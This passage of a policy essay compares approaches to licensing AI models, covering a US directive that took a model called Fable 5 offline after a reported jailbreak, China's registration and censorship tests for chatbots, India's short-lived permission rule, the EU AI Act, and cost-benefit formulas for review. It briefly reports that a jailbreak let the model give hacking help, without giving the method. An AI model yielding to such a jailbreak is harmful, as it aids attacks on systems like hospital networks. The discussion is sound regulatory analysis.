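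Defenders of the restrictions thought the delay was small compared with the stakes. The delays were short. If a model earns money for 12 months, the 19 days that the public went without Fable 5 would be about 5% of its commercial life, and GPT-5.6's 12 days about 3%. Both are far shorter than the three-month review that opponents of licensing fear. But even a short delay is a waste if it makes nobody safer. The restrictions also hurt security, because trusted partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws before criminals did went without it for two weeks.

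### Whether rules would have changed the outcome

Considering what would have happened to Amazon's report had the FRONTIER Act applied helps separate the problems of having a gatekeeper from those of having no rules. A few minor flaws could hardly have met the Act's standard of an imminent catastrophic risk. But if the Commerce Secretary had thought the danger urgent enough, the Secretary could still have used an emergency order to take the model offline on 12 June, and Anthropic might have waited 40 days to reach a judge.

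Anthropic therefore got its model back by negotiation in less than half the time it might have taken to reach court under the bill. The company is rich, has staff to spare and computing power to offer, and could keep selling its older models in the meantime. Marlow has only one coding model and much less to bargain with, so it would benefit more from a written procedure.

Anthropic's framework would not have let the agency act on Amazon's tip alone, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed online until Anthropic or its evaluator confirmed the danger, even if the tip had been right.

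A statute could fix most of what critics object to, including the missing reasons, the undefined terms, the lack of an appeal and the secret list of partners. But an official who hears on a Friday that criminals may be able to hack with a public model would still have to act before anyone could check the claim, and would be blamed if the model stayed up and an attack shut down a hospital. The episode therefore counts more against gatekeeping without rules than against gatekeeping itself. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the episode would also support the second objection, because it would be a clear false refusal.

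This case is a poor test of expert review in particular. Experts had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and CAISI's researchers reportedly thought well of the safeguards. Nobody outside the government knows whether any of those experts recommended the directive or whether political appointees decided without them. Even if the directive was a mistake, a single case involving a company already in court with the administration cannot show how often officials would make the same mistake.

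### Whether it prevented any harm

No public evidence shows that anyone used Amazon's technique in an attack. This is only weak evidence that the shutdown was unnecessary, because Fable 5 had been public for just three days when it went offline. For the shutdown to have prevented harm, the technique would have had to work on harder targets than those in the report. Someone would also have had to discover and use it before Anthropic fixed it, without being able to get the same help from another model. Anthropic's tests covered only whether other models could give the same help, and only for easy targets. The directive may have pushed Anthropic to build the new filter sooner, but the company could have trained the filter with the model still online.

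A few records would go a long way towards an answer:

- **Amazon's report, with the prompts.** Independent testers could repeat the technique on difficult targets and compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.
- **The assessment behind the 12 June letter.** It would reveal what officials believed that day, and whether they had asked CAISI.
- **CAISI's test results.** Those from before the launch would show whether its examiners had missed the technique or had seen something similar and judged it harmless.
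- **Anthropic's logs for 9–12 June.** They could reveal whether anyone else had used the technique. The company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so the logs may be gone unless it set them aside.
- **The 28 messages about trusted partners.** Together with any requests that officials turned down, they would help show whether politics influenced who got access.

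Protect Democracy has narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government runs with AI companies. Even if it obtained all of these records, the public would learn how the system works but not whether the shutdown stopped an attack. Congress could demand the records this request leaves out. An inspector general with the right clearance could also run the comparison and keep the benchmark secret, publishing only whether the jailbroken Fable 5 was better at hacking than the models that stayed online.

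## How China, India and the European Union gate AI

The American framework is secret and officially voluntary, while China's is compulsory and the government publishes much of what an applicant has to submit. Chinese officials have reviewed public chatbots before launch since 2023, so both sides of the licensing debate cite their record. India asked for something similar but withdrew the request within two weeks. The European Union lets companies release general-purpose models first but can order the models off the market afterwards.

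### Registering a chatbot in China

Suppose Marlow were a Chinese company that wanted to offer its coding model to the public. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. Marlow files its algorithm in a national registry that dates from 2022. This step is largely a formality.
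2. Because the public will use the model, Marlow makes a second, much harder filing with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It encloses a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. Marlow gives the officials test accounts, and they question the model themselves or have an outside agency do it. If they dislike the answers, Marlow retrains the model and they test it again.
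4. Once they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public list, and Marlow can launch.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe this double filing. A company that only builds an app on another company's registered model can use a lighter local procedure.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang noted that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials get access to a service before launch and can keep it offline. Strictly speaking, no company fails, because one that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some may repeat this process for a long time.

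### What the model has to answer

The national standard for these assessments took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and the second includes harming the national image. Others are familiar elsewhere, such as pornography, sex discrimination and breach of copyright.

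Marlow would write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with extra questions on politics and discrimination, and update them every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Marlow would also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so to pass, a model has to answer questions about politics without producing any of the listed risks.

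The companies run these tests themselves. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft required a model to refuse more than 95% of the questions it should refuse, and that provincial offices often wanted higher scores. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to aim for 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. Officials then ran their own tests, whose details are secret. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected those tests to focus on content.

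None of the 31 risks specifically concerns hacking or biological weapons. An earlier technical document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told companies to pay attention to models that could write malware, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but the draft national standard dropped that passage. A Chinese Marlow could therefore meet the written standard with a model able to shut down a hospital's network, as long as the model gave the required answers about the Communist Party. Officials might notice the hacking ability in their own tests, but nothing published requires them to look for it.

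The pass mark would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. When a model gives forbidden opinions one time in ten, censors can still catch many of them with keyword filters. But a terrorist could get working instructions for a pathogen from a model with the same failure rate by asking repeatedly.

### How many services pass, and how long they wait

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to official figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that took the lighter route.

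The government does not publish refusals or withdrawn applications, so these totals cannot show how strict the review is. In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. Many of the others came from research institutes that may never have applied.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and found that review of a newly developed model typically took two to five months. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, companies rushed to use it, but the surge of deployments reached the registry only about three months later. In February 2026, Beijing city officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average wait there to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

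Marlow would lose a sixth of its model's 12-month commercial life to a two-month wait, and more than 40% to a five-month wait. But it would probably wait only once. Qian found that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and most updates never appear. The national standard calls for companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but doesn't define "important".

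Dozens of Chinese cities give companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $715,000) for each registration filing, because local governments like to boast about how many models they have. For a small developer, the reward could cover a good part of the compliance cost that critics of licensing worry about.

Foreign companies have a harder time getting approval in China. Apple introduced its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 and got Chinese approval in July 2026, about 21 months later. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *Einigung mit Behörden*, explains that Apple had to work with local partners, Alibaba and Baidu, because China does not let foreign companies run generative AI services alone. Apple presumably spent some of that time finding partners and adapting the product rather than waiting for an examiner.

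### Changes in 2026

Chinese regulators now do more to police AI products after launch. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. New rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July, and the Cyberspace Administration of China registered the first AI services that run on the phone itself. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much of the tougher enforcement to requirements that companies label AI-generated content.

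The Chinese government is also setting up controls on models that leave the country. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for publishing their models openly and licensing them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the export controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on foreign servers, but not to foreigners using a Chinese model through a website or app. The controls would therefore cover the release of open weights, which the American framework apparently leaves out.

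### Two lessons from China

Supporters of licensing point out that Chinese developers advanced quickly under an approval system and stayed within months of the American leaders. This is good evidence against the claim that any approval requirement stops progress. It is much weaker evidence about how reviewing every frontier model would affect progress, because China's approval requirement does not cover training, internal use, overseas services or most updates. DeepSeek's engineers could improve their models all year without the CAC's approval. Nobody knows how fast they would have advanced without the requirement.

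Opponents point to the test questions. Their argument relies less on inference, because the published standard states the political conditions. A supporter can fairly answer that China censored books, films and websites long before it had chatbots, so licensing did not create the censorship. Still, the registration system made the censorship easier to enforce. If a chatbot criticises the government, officials can send it back for retraining until the criticism stops instead of banning it, and the public never sees the earlier version.

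China also, unusually, lets AI companies help write the national standard they are judged by. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement may have made the rules more practical, but CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter ones when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast. Industry influence does not seem to have changed the political requirements, which suggests that an approval system can be lenient towards companies but strict about speech.

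### India's two-week permission rule

In late February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described some of his policies that way, and a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory. Anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users would need the "explicit permission of the Government of India", and platforms had 15 days to report how they had complied.

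The advisory did not explain how to apply for permission, what officials would test or how long they would take. Start-up founders and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Others asked how a small company could know whether its model counted as unreliable, since every language model makes mistakes. On 4 March the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the requirement was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, although the text made no such exception. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the legal power to impose a permission requirement through an advisory.

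On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models and AI-generated content instead.

The rule did not last long enough for anyone to measure its effect on releases, but it is useful evidence of how gates begin. Officials turned to a permission requirement days after a chatbot had embarrassed the prime minister, the kind of motive that opponents on liberty grounds fear. Their quick retreat under public criticism is somewhat reassuring about accountability. But the critics included well-known founders and investors with large audiences, and a complaint from Marlow alone might have achieved nothing.

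India's *AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published in November 2025, do not require permission to release a model. They are voluntary, rely mostly on existing laws, and list "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. They give India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research, but not a veto. The government kept considerable power over what people see, however. Binding rules in force since February 2026 require platforms to label realistic AI-generated material and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order.

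### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats uses of AI differently from general-purpose models. Suppose a company uses Marlow's model to build a tool that screens job applications. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the tool would need a conformity assessment before it went on sale, but the company would do this itself and no official would have to approve the tool. The company would check its risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, then sign a declaration, attach the EU's CE mark and enter the tool in a public database.

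Makers of AI-controlled medical devices often must get a certificate from a "notified body", an outside organisation, private or public, that a national government has authorised, because EU law already required one for such devices. Certain biometric systems may also need one. Such certification is licensing in the strict sense, but it covers only a small part of the market.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to begin applying in August 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So the part of the Act that most resembles pre-approval has not yet produced any results to study.

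### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Marlow could release the model itself in Europe on 1 March without a licence, but it would have to meet other requirements. Since August 2025 the developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Marlow would then have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

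The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that EU law covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. It also notes that the Act's text does not require third-party evaluation. The wider list of harms gives the Commission more room both to act against a dangerous model and to argue about what a model says.

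Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. This system resembles Anthropic's proposal more than the FDA's system.

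A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission does not have to act on it, and the panel cannot stop a release. Supporters of divided power should like this arrangement, because the experts can issue a formal warning but the Commission decides what to do about it.

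Voters still have only indirect control over the Commission. The European Parliament can dismiss it only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority, which it is very unlikely to do over one model. Courts offer a more practical check. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Effects on releases and investment

No study has isolated the AI Act's effect on releases or investment. Companies have held products back from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models there because the rules were too unpredictable. But its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about using people's posts as training data, a privacy law issue. Meta also had an interest in blaming regulation.

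The closest measured effect comes from that privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 2018. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third disappeared after the law took effect, while the number of new apps fell by half. The law did not require developers to have a licence, so ordinary duties backed by large fines can also discourage small companies. However, a phone app costs far less to make than a frontier model, and many app developers would have given up over a modest legal bill.

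### Why the comparison is limited

China, India and the European Union differ in many ways besides how they gate AI. American restrictions on advanced chips slow Chinese developers down, but those developers benefit from a home market largely closed to ChatGPT and Claude. European companies had less money to invest than American ones long before the AI Act. India has a huge number of AI users but few companies that train frontier models, so a permission rule there would have mostly affected foreign developers.

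Companies also choose where to launch. Bit Wise suggested that some Chinese developers might release products overseas first while waiting for approval at home. If Marlow expected a slow review in China and a possible recall in Europe, it might start in India. A simple count of launches would then make India's rules look good for innovation, even if Marlow would have built the same model under all three systems. Comparing one model's launch dates across countries would avoid part of this problem, but it would leave out models that companies decided not to build.

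## How regulators weigh harm prevented against benefit lost

A government choosing between the Chinese, Indian and European approaches has to decide whether reviewing a model does more good than harm. Supporters point to the disasters a review might prevent, and opponents point to the useful models it would block or delay. A simple formula puts both on one scale:

V = q·s·H − (1 − q)·f·r·B − D

V is the net value of reviewing one model. The other letters stand for the quantities people disagree about:

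- q is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- s is the share of dangerous models that examiners catch.
- H is the net harm of releasing a dangerous model, after subtracting any good it does.
- f is the share of safe models that examiners wrongly refuse.
- r is the share of a safe model's benefit that a refusal destroys. It is 1 if the refusal is permanent, and lower if the model comes out later.
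- B is the benefit of a safe model.
- D is the cost of the delay that review imposes on every model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model like Marlow's has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one would do $500 billion of net harm. Examiners catch 80% of the dangerous models but also refuse 10% of the safe ones, permanently. A safe model is worth $50 billion, and the delay costs $1 billion. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often AI examiners make either mistake.

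| Case | Harm prevented ($bn) | Benefit lost ($bn) | Delay ($bn) | V ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4.00 | 4.95 | 1.00 | −1.95 |
| Examiners refuse only 2% of safe models | 4.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +2.01 |
| Refusals are temporary and destroy 25% of the benefit | 4.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 | +1.76 |

With the original values, review does more harm than good. Either change would reverse that, even if the examiners didn't catch any additional dangerous models.

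Review breaks even when q, the share of models that are dangerous, is about 1.5%. Someone who thinks 1% of models are dangerous should therefore oppose this review, while someone who thinks 2% are dangerous should support it, even if they agree about everything else. General arguments about innovation or safety would not settle their dispute.

Under the same formula, a stricter pass mark is worthwhile in the original case only if it catches about ten more percentage points of dangerous models for each extra point of safe models it blocks. Catching one more point of dangerous models is worth $50 million per model reviewed, but refusing one more point of safe models costs $495 million.

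This simple version leaves out some effects of review. If Marlow removes the hacking ability because it expects an examination, the examiners catch nothing, and the formula doesn't count the harm that review prevented. It also treats every dangerous model as equally bad and assumes that companies will submit the same models however strict the examiners are.

### How strict drug trials should be

The closest calculation comes from medicine. A standard drug trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be if regulators wanted patients to lose as little health as possible.

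Their model assumes that a new drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with harmful side effects. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version with the same title, scored the harm from each mistake from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They gave side effects 0.07, prostate cancer 0.05, and pancreatic cancer 0.71, because it is deadly and treatments are poor. They searched for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected loss, counting the patients who would have to wait for a longer trial to finish.

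The analysis found that a useless drug should have a 27.9% chance of passing for pancreatic cancer, more than ten times the standard, and a 1.2% chance for prostate cancer, about half the standard. The published version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market group, cited Montazerhodjat and Lo's work as evidence that the FDA is far too cautious and fills an "invisible graveyard" with patients who never got a good drug. The results partly support this. The best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied. But it was stricter for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer, and those diseases are much more common than pancreatic cancer.

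An AI agency could take the same approach and set a different pass mark for each kind of model. It would be more lenient towards Marlow's drug model, if no other treatment was in sight, than towards Marlow's tenth writing assistant. But it could not use the same numbers, because a drug's side effects harm the patients who take it, who may be dying anyway, while an AI-assisted epidemic would kill people who had nothing to gain from the model.

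The assumption that half of all new drugs work may also fail, because a lenient regulator attracts worse drugs. Suppose a trial costs $200 million and approval is worth $1 billion to the company. At a 27.9% threshold, even a drug the company knows to be useless has an expected payoff of $279 million, so the company expects to profit from running the trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a threshold of roughly a quarter of the ratio of the trial's cost to the value of approval, which is 5% in this example. A follow-up, *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), suggests that the FDA might loosen its threshold for less lucrative drugs, since companies have less reason to gamble on them.

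AI examiners could face a worse version of this problem, because resubmitting a model costs much less than repeating a drug trial. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each review, a company that submits it five times has a 67% chance of approval. That figure assumes the examiners start afresh each time. To lower it, they should keep records of earlier failures and treat lightly revised models with suspicion.

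The FDA is becoming somewhat more flexible. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's draft guidance allows some trials without a fixed target for the false-positive rate, if the company and the agency agree in advance and the company justifies the design in other ways.

### Harms too large to price

The method works best when the harm prevented (H) is large but ordinary, such as a week without hospital computers, and much less well when there is a small chance of enormous harm.

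Suppose a dangerous model usually causes $500 billion of harm but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion. With the other values unchanged, V is about −$1.2 billion, so review is still a mistake. If the chance is 1 in 100, V rises to +$6 billion. Because only 1% of models are dangerous, these chances equal 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per model, and the decision depends on which is closer to the truth. No examiner can tell those two probabilities apart, and there are no similar past disasters from which to estimate them.

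Money is also an awkward measure of mass death. Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks, and for Americans they often arrive at about $10 million. Jones (2025) pointed out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that at this rate a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than annual US output per person. For larger risks, the figure soon exceeds what people could pay. If everyone dies, nobody is left to receive compensation, and the calculation must still include some value for people who would otherwise have been born later.

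Jones found that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even with no weight given to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion, or 20,000 times CAISI's annual budget. The result depends on how well the spending works, so it supports a large safety effort more than licensing in particular.

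In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compared economic growth directly with the risk of extinction. He imagined an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a constant chance of killing everyone. The average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, each year of using the AI brings a 10% gain in consumption and an expected loss equivalent to 6%, so it is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people should switch the AI off at once.

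At the 1% risk, society should still stop running the AI eventually, because extra consumption matters less as people get richer, and they have more to lose by dying. How soon depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, Jones calculated that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times higher but carry a one in three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, in which extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

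Jones said he made up the 1% and 2% risks, so his results are not forecasts. They do show that people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to continue. He also found that if AI cures diseases and lets people live much longer, even a cautious society should accept considerably more risk, because the benefit is then in lives as well as goods. Marlow's drug model would therefore have a stronger claim to approval than a coding model that earned the same amount of money.

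### Whether to wait and learn

The formula treats each decision as final, but a regulator that refuses a model today can approve it next year. It cannot take back the model's weights once it has let Marlow publish them. Waiting therefore has some value if the regulator will know more later, though economists disagree about how it would learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that we learn how risky a technology is as time passes. In their main example, a new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to be disastrous. If it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then give it up. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

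Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that society should adopt such a technology gradually, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. Full adoption took about 40 years in one version of their example and almost 60 in another, where the technology improved faster. Faster improvement delayed adoption because they assumed that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When they assumed instead that the damage was smaller than what the technology produced, faster improvement led to faster adoption.

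The slow timetable depends heavily on another assumption, that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under the formula, no industry should adopt it for roughly the first 9 to 18 years. Businesses already find AI useful, so the example is little help in deciding how fast they should adopt it now. The argument for caution where a mistake would be hard to reverse does not depend on that timetable.

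Gans (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by assuming that people learn about harms by using the technology. Suppose Marlow's model would bring $10 billion in benefits a year, but there is a 15% chance that it would also do $100 billion of damage a year. Releasing it has an expected loss of $5 billion in the first year. By the end of that year, everyone knows whether the model is harmful. Marlow withdraws it if it is, but there is an 85% chance that it is safe and brings another $10 billion in the second year. The expected gain over the two years is $3.5 billion, so releasing the model is better than refusing it.

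If Marlow could not withdraw the model, it would lose another $5 billion on average in the second year, and releasing the model would be a mistake. Gans found that when a release is irreversible, learning through use makes an optimistic regulator more careful, though it may persuade a mildly pessimistic one to allow limited use.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's work, described the argument for precaution as "turned on its head". This is fair for harms that only show up in ordinary life, such as the effect of chatbots on pupils' homework. But Gans's argument is much weaker for epidemics. If somebody used a drug model to design a pathogen, Marlow could withdraw the model but could not undo the harm, because the pathogen would keep spreading. Learning about the danger this way would do as much damage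 as the disaster the lesson was supposed to prevent.

### Testing on a few users first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine a middle course in which a regulator either allows a full release at once or limits the model to a small group of users, and then uses what it learns to approve or withdraw the model. Under their assumptions, this does better than taxing developers for the harm they cause.

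The tax fails because developers and the public disagree about the risk. Marlow's model has a 15% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, so society expects $15 billion of damage. If the law makes Marlow pay for any damage in full, but its executives sincerely believe the chance is only 5%, they expect to pay $5 billion and release the model to earn $10 billion. This would happen even if Marlow were rich enough to pay, so it is a second reason liability fails, in addition to the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns.

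In this model, testing on a few users serves no purpose when a release can't be reversed, and the regulator should either allow the release or forbid it. This applies to open weights, because a developer who gives them to 1,000 people can't be sure that nobody else will get a copy.

Opponents of licensing can fairly object that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs about risk and assume that developers are too optimistic. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will block useful models but still count as optimal by the paper's standard. The analysis also leaves out the costs of regulatory capture and compliance, which the paper's conclusion acknowledges as real problems.

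Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo to support limits that change as evidence arrives. An agency could, for example, let Marlow serve 10,000 users, then a million, then everyone, as long as each stage revealed no serious problem.

### How the tools of regulation change the sum

Since 1981, American presidents have told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. The instruction covers a rule that sets up a licensing system but usually not each licence. Where officials cannot estimate a benefit, White House guidance from 2003 suggests calculating how large it would have to be to justify the rule. Agencies have done this for anti-terrorism rules, because nobody knows how many attacks a rule will prevent. An AI agency could do the same and publish its break-even q. Congress and the public could then debate whether more than 1.5% of models are dangerous,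 which is a clearer question than whether AI is safe.

The precautionary principle gives more weight to the harm prevented. Governments endorsed a mild version at the 1992 Rio summit, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe, which in effect leaves the lost benefit out of the calculation. A 1958 American law did this for food additives by banning any that caused cancer in people or animals, and a 1960 law did the same for colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used the 1960 law to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food because it had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

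In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) saw the March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months as an application of the precautionary principle. He preferred small-scale experiments that would reveal harms early enough to limit them.

The best-known criticism of the precautionary principle is in *Laws of Fear* (2005) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews agencies' cost-benefit analyses. He argued that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because regulation creates risks of its own. It would forbid releasing Marlow's drug model, which might start an epidemic, but also forbid withholding it, since about 50 patients a year would then die. Sunstein thought people miss this contradiction because they notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and overlook the others.

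In later work, including *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he accepted precaution in some cases, arguing that when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst outcome would be catastrophic, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This argument fits extinction better than the drug model, because somebody has estimated the drug model's risks. It also requires judging which dangers are plausible enough to count, since people can imagine almost any decision leading to catastrophe.

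Risk tiers, like those in the EU's AI Act, raise q among the models that get a full review. Suppose the agency expects one dangerous model in every 100, and a quick screening picks 20 of the 100 for full review. If the screening catches the dangerous model nine times out of ten, q among those 20 is 4.5%. With the other values unchanged, reviewing each of them is worth about $12.2 billion, whereas reviewing all 100 loses $1.95 billion per model. However, one dangerous model in ten never gets a full review.

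A time limit on decisions reduces D, but it can also reduce s if examiners rush. In the original case, a deadline that halves the cost of delay saves $500 million per model. If it also causes examiners to catch 70% of dangerous models instead of 80%, expected harm rises by $500 million, which cancels the saving.

Sunset clauses make a law or an order expire unless somebody renews it. A sunset clause on a refusal lowers r, because a safe model that was refused will eventually come out. The 90-day limit on final orders in the FRONTIER Act works this way. An expiry date on an approval can instead lower H by limiting how long a dangerous model stays in use, if the developer can still withdraw it.

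A sunset clause on the licensing law limits how long a mistaken system can last, though it does not change any single decision. This is useful for AI, where every number in the formula may be out of date within a year or two. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews expires every five years, which forces legislators to look at it again. Congress has renewed it each time since 1992, often with changes. A deadline also gives lobbyists a regular chance to ask for favours, since Congress has to pass something.

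Regulatory sandboxes let companies try a product on a limited number of users under supervision. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, more than 50 financial regulators have adopted them since Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015, and the EU's AI Act provides for them too. A sandbox lowers r, because some people benefit from the model while the agency decides. It can also improve s and f by giving examiners better evidence. It also reduces H during the trial, at least for harms that grow with the number of users. But a single malicious user could be enough to start an epidemic, so for Marlow's drug model, who gets access matters more than how many do. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations as a real example of their limited test, and that release relied on choosing the users carefully.

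### What the law keeps out of the sum

Opponents who object to licensing on grounds of liberty could ask for the formula to include a value for liberty. Suppose Congress valued the freedom to release a model that criticises the government at $3 billion. An official who wanted to suppress Marlow's chatbot during an election would then only have to claim that its answers had a 1% chance of causing riots that would do $400 billion of damage. The expected harm would be $4 billion, so the formula would allow censorship. Any finite price for a right has the same weakness, because a frightened or dishonest official can always estimate a larger harm.

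The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses. It adds Marlow's profits to the losses of patients who never used the model, so the total can be positive even if those patients get nothing. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should be "side constraints", or limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, instead of one more thing to maximise.

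American law treats the protection of speech roughly as a constraint on this weighing. An agency may weigh the harms and benefits of a model's hacking abilities, but it may not refuse a model because of its political opinions, even if the weighing favors refusal. The *Freedman* safeguards apply to any film censor, however harmful the censor believes the film to be. These constraints are not absolute. *Near* makes an exception for the sailing dates of troop ships because the harm would be so great, and under strict scrutiny courts ask whether the government's reason is compelling. But the government must meet a high standard in court before the harm counts at all, rather than simply adding it to a total.

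Democratic control fits the formula even less well, because voters' ability to remove decision-makers does not rise or fall with each model. Democratic control also affects the formula itself, because somebody has to decide whether an epidemic death counts for more than other deaths and whether profits count at all. Congress can make those choices by telling an agency what it may consider, as it did in the clean-air law. When the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2001, it also ruled that the law did not let the agency consider costs in setting air-quality standards.

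Regulators can still calculate how much harm a constraint would add. If a 30-day deadline that protects developers from political delay caused examiners to catch 60% of dangerous models instead of 80%, expected harm in the worked example would rise by $1 billion per model. Some voters would accept that increase to keep officials from delaying applications, and others would want a longer deadline.
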